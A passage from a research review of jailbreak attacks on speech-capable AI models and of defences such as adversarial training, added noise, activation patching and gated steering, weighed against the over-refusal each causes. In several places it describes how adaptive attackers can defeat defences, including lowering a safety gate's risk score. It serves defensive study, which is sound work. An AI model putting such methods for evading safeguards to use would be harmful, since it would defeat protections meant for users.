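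| Qwen2.5-Omni | 30.09 | 0.58 | 24.92 | 5.92 |

The paper describes these as each model's most vulnerable version, but all three models had higher AdvBench rates elsewhere, including the 87.12% for Kimi-Audio. The team didn't measure how many harmless questions the models refused with the prompt. The AOR-Bench results of Yang, Chun and colleagues suggest that the number could be considerable. And since the experiment used only unaltered requests, it doesn't show whether the models would still refuse if an attacker altered the audio.

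Another option is to include refusals in the fine-tuning data, as developers can when they first build a model. Qi and colleagues tried this when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset. Adding 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples reduced the share of answers with the worst grade from 31.8% to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% respectively, still far above the original model's 5.5%. Adding more is not a sure solution, because *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that too many safety examples make text models refuse harmless questions.

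### Whether the models gained anything

The lost safety would be a trade-off for capability only if performance improved. Roh and colleagues tested the general ability of the fine-tuned models on spoken reasoning tasks from Big-Bench Hard before giving the same models the safety prompt.

| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 63.7 | 58.4 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 52.5 | 48.5 |
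| Qwen2.5-Omni | 59.5 | 60.2 |

Two models got worse, and the third, Qwen2.5-Omni, hardly changed. The scores on the four tasks are consistent with 250 questions per task, so Qwen2.5-Omni's gain would be 7 more correct answers out of 1,000, which could easily be due to chance. Kimi-Audio's accuracy on a task that involves working out who is telling the truth dropped from 68.0% to 51.6%.

The team wanted to know whether fine-tuning had damaged the models generally. These drops are much smaller than the increases in harmful answers on AdvBench, but they don't show whether the models improved at the task they trained on. The paper reports no accuracy on new SD-QA or MMSU questions, where an improvement would be most likely, so the experiment shows that fine-tuning can make models less safe, but not that greater capability was the reason. The safety-tuned Mistral in *SpeechGuard* is better evidence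 of a trade-off, because its helpfulness rose as its plain safety fell.

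## Defences against altered audio and what they cost in helpfulness

To keep a speech model refusing harmful requests when someone alters the audio, developers can train it on altered recordings or add a safeguard that works while the model is answering. Both approaches have sharply reduced jailbreak success rates in tests, but some of the tests did not measure helpfulness, and most used attacks that were not designed to get around the defence.

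### Training on altered recordings

In adversarial training, the model learns to refuse recordings that an attack has just altered to make it comply. In *SpeechGuard* (2024), Peri and colleagues considered this impractical for language models because it takes so much computation. A year later Alexos and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that paper, did it with two small Flan-T5 backbones of 800 million and 3 billion parameters.

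The objective has two levels. If x is a harmful recording, f the model and L the penalty when an answer departs from a given target, the inner level looks for the most damaging perturbation:

δ* = the small change δ with the lowest L( f(x + δ), compliant answer )

The outer level adjusts the model's weights to minimise

average over harmful recordings of L( f(x + δ*), refusal )

A perturbation that works on the current model may fail after the next weight update, so the team computed new perturbations for every batch. The paper's formula lowers the loss on the compliant answer at both levels, which would train the model to comply, but the paper's algorithm follows the objective above.

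Training alternates between two kinds of epoch, or pass through a dataset. In one, the model learns to refuse altered versions of 6,600 harmful questions, about four hours of synthetic speech. In the other, it learns to answer unaltered harmless questions. The full harmless set has 160,000 questions, about 24 for every harmful one.

The table shows how the models did under a strong white-box attack on 66 harmful questions that they had not seen in training.

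| Backbone | Training | Harmless questions used | Safe answers (of 66) | Safe (%) | Relevant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | No refusal training | 160,000 | 8 | 12.1 | 78 |
| 3B | Ordinary safety tuning | 160,000 | 32 | 48.5 | 83 |
| 3B | Adversarial | 25,000 | 12 | 18.2 | 77 |
| 3B | Adversarial | 50,000 | 40 | 60.6 | 84 |
| 3B | Adversarial | 160,000 | 47 | 71.2 | 86 |
| 800M | No refusal training | 160,000 | 3 | 4.5 | 53 |
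| 800M | Ordinary safety tuning | 160,000 | 5 | 7.6 | 69 |
| 800M | Adversarial | 25,000 | 17 | 25.8 | 75 |
| 800M | Adversarial | 50,000 | 22 | 33.3 | 79 |
| 800M | Adversarial | 160,000 | 13 | 19.7 | 81 |

With the full set of harmless questions, adversarial training kept the larger model safe on 15 more questions than ordinary safety tuning did, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. But the altered audio may not be the only cause. The paper describes ordinary tuning as further training on the harmful questions after the model had learned from the harmless ones. If this tuning didn't alternate with epochs on harmless questions, as adversarial training did, the two methods also differ in that way.

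The amount of harmless data mattered a great deal for the larger model. With only 25,000 harmless questions, adversarial training left it less safe under attack than ordinary tuning did. More harmless data went with more robustness. This is the closest available evidence on whether general instruction data weakens robustness, because Peri and colleagues never attacked the models they trained without such data. The reason for the result is unclear, since the number of epochs was fixed and a smaller dataset therefore also meant less training.

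The team suggests that too much harmless data may cause the 800-million-parameter model to overfit. The evidence is weak, because the best and worst results differ by only nine answers, which could be chance. All three versions of the model still gave harmful answers to most of the questions.

The attacker in these tests had full access to the model after adversarial training. Safety fell for every model as the attack ran longer, and the 71.2% doesn't come from the longest run, so a longer attack might succeed more often. The tests also used the same kind of attack as the training. In *PIPETTE* (2026), a study of text-based agents, larger sets of training attacks and higher success rates during training didn't guarantee robustness later, probably because the attacks covered too few distinct strategies.

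### How much the judge could have missed

For the best model, the LLM judge flagged 19 of 66 answers as unsafe, but it had caught only 65% of unsafe answers when checked against human labels. If every flag was right and the 65% applies here, the true number of unsafe answers is about

19 / 0.65 = 29

The correction would leave the adversarially trained model with 37 safe answers out of 66, or 56%. For the safety-tuned model, it would raise the number of flagged answers from 34 to 52, leaving 14 safe ones. The advantage of adversarial training would then grow from 15 answers to 23.

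But the judge can't have missed the same share of unsafe answers for every model. It flagged 58 answers from the larger model without refusal training. If those were 65% of the model's unsafe answers, the total would be 89, which is more than the number of questions. If those flags were right, the judge caught at least 88% of that model's unsafe answers. Openly compliant answers may be easier to recognise than ones that hedge or begin with a refusal.

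This could also make adversarial training look better than it is. If the judge caught 90% of the safety-tuned model's unsafe answers but only 65% of the adversarially trained model's, the true counts of safe answers would be 28 and 37, a difference of nine. Alexos and colleagues argue that using the same judge instructions for all models makes the comparison fair, but it is fair only if the judge makes similar errors on each model.

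### Whether the trained model stayed helpful

Alexos and colleagues present their method as a way to gain robustness while retaining helpfulness, but they scored only responses to harmful questions, for safety and relevance. They conclude that adversarial training caused no unnecessary loss of performance because the larger model's safety score without an attack rose from 97.0% to 100%. A model that refused every question would also score 100% for safety, and it would probably score well for relevance because the judging resembles *SpeechGuard*'s, where refusals count as relevant.

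In the training data, two public text-to-speech systems produced the harmful questions, an in-house system produced the harmless ones, and all the altered recordings were harmful. The model could therefore have learned to refuse partly because of the synthetic voice or traces of the perturbation. The test questions came from the same pool as the harmful training questions, so a model that relied on these cues would still score well on safety. Testing harmless questions in the voices used for the harmful ones, with and without perturbations, would show whether the model relies on these cues.

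Studies of text models often measure both helpfulness and safety. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026), for example, reports how often six attacks succeed and how often judges prefer a model's answers when it is given ordinary instructions.

A model that refuses altered audio may also fail to sustain the refusal. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a language model generates each token from the ones before it, so an attacked model can open with a refusal and switch to compliance a few tokens later. *SpeechGuard*'s jailbroken models sometimes did this. A model that has learned a standard refusal may never have learned to correct its own unsafe continuation.

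### Why robustness might cost accuracy

The idea that making a model more robust reduces its accuracy comes largely from research on image classifiers. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) constructed a two-class problem in which this trade-off is unavoidable. One feature of each input indicates the correct class with probability p, and small changes can't alter it. Many other features are each weakly correlated with the class. Together they identify it almost perfectly, but an attacker can reverse all of them with small changes.

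Let a be a classifier's accuracy when the sturdy feature points to the right class, and b its accuracy when that feature points to the wrong one. Its ordinary error rate is

e = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)

With the hints reversed, an input from one class looks exactly like an input from the other class whose sturdy feature has the same value. Every answer that would have been right for the other class is now wrong, so the accuracy under attack is

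p(1 − b) + (1 − p)(1 − a)

When p is at least one half, this can't exceed

p / (1 − p) × e

If p is 0.95, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy gets at most 19 × 1% = 19% right under attack. A classifier that uses only the sturdy feature gets 95% right with or without the attack, which is 4 points lower in ordinary use and at least 76 points higher under attack.

Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error rate under attack into two parts:

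error under attack = ordinary error + share of correct answers that a small change can overturn

Their training method, TRADES, minimises

loss on the clean input + β × (largest difference between the answers to the clean input and to a slightly altered one)

A higher β gives steadier answers but may lower accuracy. The β term applies to every training input. By contrast, the adversarial training by Alexos and colleagues alters only harmful recordings, so it never teaches the model to keep answering harmless questions when their audio is altered.

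### Whether the argument applies to spoken questions

The bound is weak when the sturdy feature is reliable. At p = 0.99, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy could still get up to 99% right under attack. The sturdy feature seems reliable for openly harmful questions, because a person listening to one of *SpeechGuard*'s altered recordings still hears the question, and the words alone show that the model should refuse. The argument therefore does not rule out a model that is both helpful and robust on clear-cut requests. A conflict is more plausible when the harm depends on tone or background sound, because a model trained to ignore suspicious sounds might also ignore useful ones.

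Tsipras and colleagues analyse a single decision between two classes. In a speech model, the corresponding decision is whether to answer or refuse, so the loss of helpfulness would appear as refusals of harmless requests. If the model's answers also got worse, for example when explaining composting, that would need another cause, such as forgetting what it learned in earlier training.

The threshold model from earlier sections shows when a defence causes over-refusal. Suppose the suspicion scores of harmful and harmless questions form bell curves four standard deviations apart, with the threshold halfway between them. The language model then refuses 97.7% of harmful questions and 2.3% of harmless ones. If an attack lowers the scores of harmful questions by two standard deviations, the model refuses only half of them. Lowering the threshold by the same amount restores the 97.7% refusal rate,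 but the model then also refuses half of all harmless questions. If training instead halves the effect of the attack, the model refuses 84% of the attacked questions and still only 2.3% of the harmless ones.

Adversarial training often makes text models less useful, though the loss depends on the method. *PIPETTE* measured how many of 97 ordinary tasks an agent completed before and after training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Qwen3-4B completed 60 tasks before training. Supervised fine-tuning on two different sets of attacks reduced this to 48 and 52, while reinforcement learning on the same sets reduced it to 53 and 59. Llama-8B dropped from 39 tasks to 15 and 16 with supervised fine-tuning, and to 29 and 25 with reinforcement learning. These differences suggest that robustness itself does not cause the whole loss, unless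 the two methods produced very different levels of robustness. Because these agents carry out tasks with tools, the figures are a poor guide to the size of the loss in spoken question answering.

### Adding noise to the recording

Some defences change the model's input rather than its training. Peri and colleagues added random noise to every recording. They reasoned that a speech encoder copes well with ordinary noise, but that the noise drowns out a carefully computed perturbation. The table shows how this affected the attacks and the models' helpfulness, in percent. A higher decibel figure means quieter noise.

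| Model | JSR, no noise | JSR, 60 dB | JSR, 30 dB | Helpfulness, no noise | Helpfulness, 60 dB | Helpfulness, 30 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan | 90.9 | 8.1 | 0.6 | 42 | 35 | 30 |
| Mistral | 93.8 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 79 | 70 | 71 |
| Mistral-FT | 93.9 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 81 | 73 | 69 |

Even with the quieter noise, at 60 dB, fewer than 9% of the altered recordings still worked. The earlier rough calculation of the attacker's advantage wouldn't predict this. It assumes that noise pushes a model towards refusal as often as towards compliance, so noise would stop at most about half of the recordings that had only just broken the model. The attacks probably depended on exact values in the recording, and the noise changed how the model responded to them.

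Peri and colleagues say that the noise doesn't significantly affect helpfulness, and that the more helpful models lose at most 15% of their usefulness. Mistral-FT's score fell from 81 to 69, a loss of 15%, or 12 more failures per 100 questions. Flan's fell from 42 to 30, a loss of 29%. Each test had only 100 questions, but helpfulness fell in all six comparisons, by 7 to 12 points.

Masked words may not explain all of the loss. The noise at 30 dB has a thousand times the energy of the noise at 60 dB, yet it lowered scores by only about 3 points more on average. The scores without noise could have been slightly high by chance, or the models could be sensitive to almost any change in the audio. Peri and colleagues suggest adding noisy speech and more general instruction data to the training, but they didn't test either remedy.

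### Patching the model's internal state

In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) tried to correct a model's activations while leaving most of its processing intact. Their white-box attack worked on 79.5% of harmful recordings with Qwen2-Audio and 91.7% with LLaMA-Omni. They then tested defences on Qwen2-Audio.

The method looks for the neurons that react most to a perturbation. For neuron i, with activation Aᵢ at each of N positions in the input, the sensitivity is

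average over positions n of | Aᵢ(xₙ + δₙ) − Aᵢ(xₙ) |

The team selected between 0.1% and 20% of neurons and tried three changes to their activations. Patching replaces them with those from a clean version of the recording, bias addition raises them by 1, and pruning sets them to zero. Patching gave the best results, in both the audio encoder and the backbone. At best, the defence stopped about 99% of the attacks.

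The next table compares the defences' effects on ordinary use. The chat score comes from AIR-Bench, and the word error rate measures how accurately the model transcribed clean speech.

| Defence | Chat score | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.77 | 2.64 |
| Noise, quietest level | 5.96 | 7.25 |
| Noise, loudest level | 5.25 | 27.88 |
| Denoising the whole recording | 6.28 | 3.40 |
| Patching 10% of encoder neurons | 6.41 | 2.86 |
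| Patching 5% of backbone neurons | 6.80 | 3.15 |
| Patching 20% of backbone neurons | 6.83 | 3.66 |

Patching the backbone doesn't seem to harm conversation, and it harms transcription only a little. But the usefulness scores and the defence's success rate come from different set-ups. To measure safety, Djanibekov and colleagues patched in activations from the original recording, before the attack had altered it, which a real defender wouldn't have. To measure usefulness, they used a version cleaned by a denoising program, as a defender would have to. The paper's main results therefore don't show how many attacks the defence stops when it uses denoised audio and achieves the reported chat scores.

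Used alone, the denoising program raised the share of attacked recordings that got a safe answer from 20.5% to 99.2%, while the chat score fell from 6.77 to 6.28. This is good evidence that little of the perturbation's effect remained in the denoised recordings, so patching from them may well work too. However, the string matching behind the safety figures can count a meaningless answer as safe. The patching defences also need about three times as much computing per question, plus the denoising.

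A model's chat score can hold steady even as it refuses more harmless questions. When *SARSteer* tested two safety prompts on Qwen2-Audio, the AIR-Bench score barely moved, from 7.43 to 7.39 with one and 7.31 with the other. Refusals of harmless questions worded like harmful ones rose from 21.6% to 36.0% and 63.6%, respectively. Few questions in a general benchmark are borderline, so a model can become much more cautious without losing many points. *SPIRIT* has no comparable test with harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

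### Voting over several noisy copies

*SpeechGuard*'s defence is a simplified form of randomised smoothing, which runs a model on many noisy copies of an input and combines the answers. *SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies randomised smoothing to images and audio. It runs the model on the original input and nine noisy copies, sorts the ten answers into two groups by meaning, and returns the most typical answer from the larger group.

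Su and colleagues tested the method only on images. Across seven categories of harmful request, it reduced the average attack success rate from 41.4% to 23.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 3.5% to 1.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Scores on questions about ordinary pictures stayed close to the original scores, and Qwen's rose slightly on one benchmark. Audio tests are left to future work, so these results can't show how much the method would help a speech model or how many spoken words the noise would obscure.

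Taking a majority vote over noisy copies of the audio helps only if the noise defeats the attack more than half the time. Suppose each of nine copies has an independent 30% chance of getting a harmful answer. The majority will then be harmful about 10% of the time. If the chance is 70%, the majority will be harmful about 90% of the time. Voting would therefore help an attacker whose perturbation still works on most noisy copies.

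### Newer defences and over-refusal

Two studies from 2026 measured over-refusal directly. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open speech models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The attackers could query the models but not read their weights. The two defences were VoiceShield, a separate classifier that screens the audio, and a safety prompt.

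| Defence | JSR, average of five attacks (%) | JSR, many voice variations (%) | JSR, many signal edits (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 45.8 | 22.3 | 17.1 |
| VoiceShield | 16.5 | 44.1 | 18.9 | 30.7 |
| Safety prompt | 6.4 | 9.8 | 2.2 | 46.1 |

VoiceShield nearly doubled the refusals of harmless requests and hardly reduced the success of attacks that tried many voices or sound edits. It helped mostly against attacks that rely on wording, such as jailbreak prompts read aloud, whose success rate fell from 17.6% to 0.4%. The safety prompt worked against every attack in the test, but it made the models refuse almost half of the harmless requests.

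A more selective approach is to intervene only when the model's activations suggest danger. In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of six speech models. The classifiers could distinguish harmless inputs from harmful ones that had received unsafe answers, even though the models showed almost no tendency to refuse the harmful ones. Other researchers found a similar gap between recognising harm and refusing it after harmless fine-tuning.

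Their defence adds a small network, the gate, which reads the state h in a middle layer and outputs a risk score g between 0 and 1. If g passes a threshold, the system changes the states in later layers:

new h = h + α × g × B(A(h))

A and B are LoRA matrices, and α sets the strength of the change. The average share of unsafe answers fell from 17.9% to 0.4% across three sets of jailbreaks and six models. It was 2.6% when the team left each test set out of training. Over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that can sound dangerous, rose by an average of 6.3 points in the main setting.

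That rise was large for some models, although Liao and colleagues call it marginal. Over-refusal went from 10.8% to 21.2% for Gemma 4 E4B and from 3.2% to 10.9% for Voxtral Small. The gate does limit the increase. On Qwen2-Audio, over-refusal rose by 5.3 points with the gate and by 21.9 points in a version that intervened on every input.

They also compared the method with earlier defences on Qwen2-Audio. One, ALMGuard, adds a computed sound meant to trigger the model's safety behaviour. The middle columns show the percentage of unsafe answers on each set of jailbreaks.

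| Defence | AJailBench | JALMBench | SACRED-Bench | Added over-refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.55 | 16.70 | 42.45 | 0 |
| Transcribing the speech with Whisper | 12.15 | 31.09 | 3.17 | 1.40 |
| Safety prompt | 9.73 | 26.96 | 33.94 | 12.00 |
| Reshaping | 11.61 | 26.32 | 38.71 | 11.33 |
| ALMGuard | 13.09 | 22.73 | 43.55 | 12.00 |
| SARSteer | 4.43 | 6.13 | 26.91 | 41.60 |
| AEGIS, test set left out of training | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 5.30 |

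Several defences made the model refuse more harmless questions without making it consistently safer. Reshaping, the method of Yang, Qu and colleagues, raised over-refusal by less than a point, but in their own tests and on easier harmless questions. The size of AEGIS's lead needs independent confirmation, because Liao and colleagues, who developed it, retrained the rival methods themselves, and developers of a new defence have less reason to tune the alternatives carefully.

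### Attackers who know about the defence

A defence that stops existing attacks may fail once an attacker takes it into account. Peri and colleagues tested this on the Flan model, using noise at 24 dB as the defence. Altered recordings succeeded 2.5% of the time when the attacker ignored the noise and 68.2% of the time when the attacker accounted for it, compared with 90.9% against the undefended model. They tested only one model and limited the attacker's effort, and they say a more persistent attacker could do better.

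The noise did force the attacker to use a much louder perturbation. On average it was 10 dB below the speech instead of 60 dB, so it had 100,000 times as much energy and people could easily hear it. The defence therefore helps when an attacker wants to hide the perturbation in a recording that someone else will play. It matters much less when the attacker is also the person asking the harmful question, because nobody else has to listen.

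In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov and colleagues tested their defences on recordings they had altered to break the undefended model. They argue that the defences withstand a highly capable attacker who can read the model's gradients, but an attacker who also knew about the defences would compute the perturbation with the denoising and patching in place, as Peri and colleagues did with noise. Denoising might still make that attack harder, but its 99.2% success against attackers who don't know about it gives little indication of how much.

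AEGIS has the same gap. Its developers used existing sets of jailbreaks and didn't test attacks that target the defence itself, so the harmful requests its gate could recognise had not been designed to look harmless to it. An attacker with the weights could try to lower the gate's risk score while making the model comply.

Research on text models has begun to test this more directly. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trained a separate attacker against each combination of model and defence, and reports that its defence still reduced attack success. In speech, the white-box tests by Alexos and colleagues come closest to this standard, because the attacker could read the model's weights, which include the defence.
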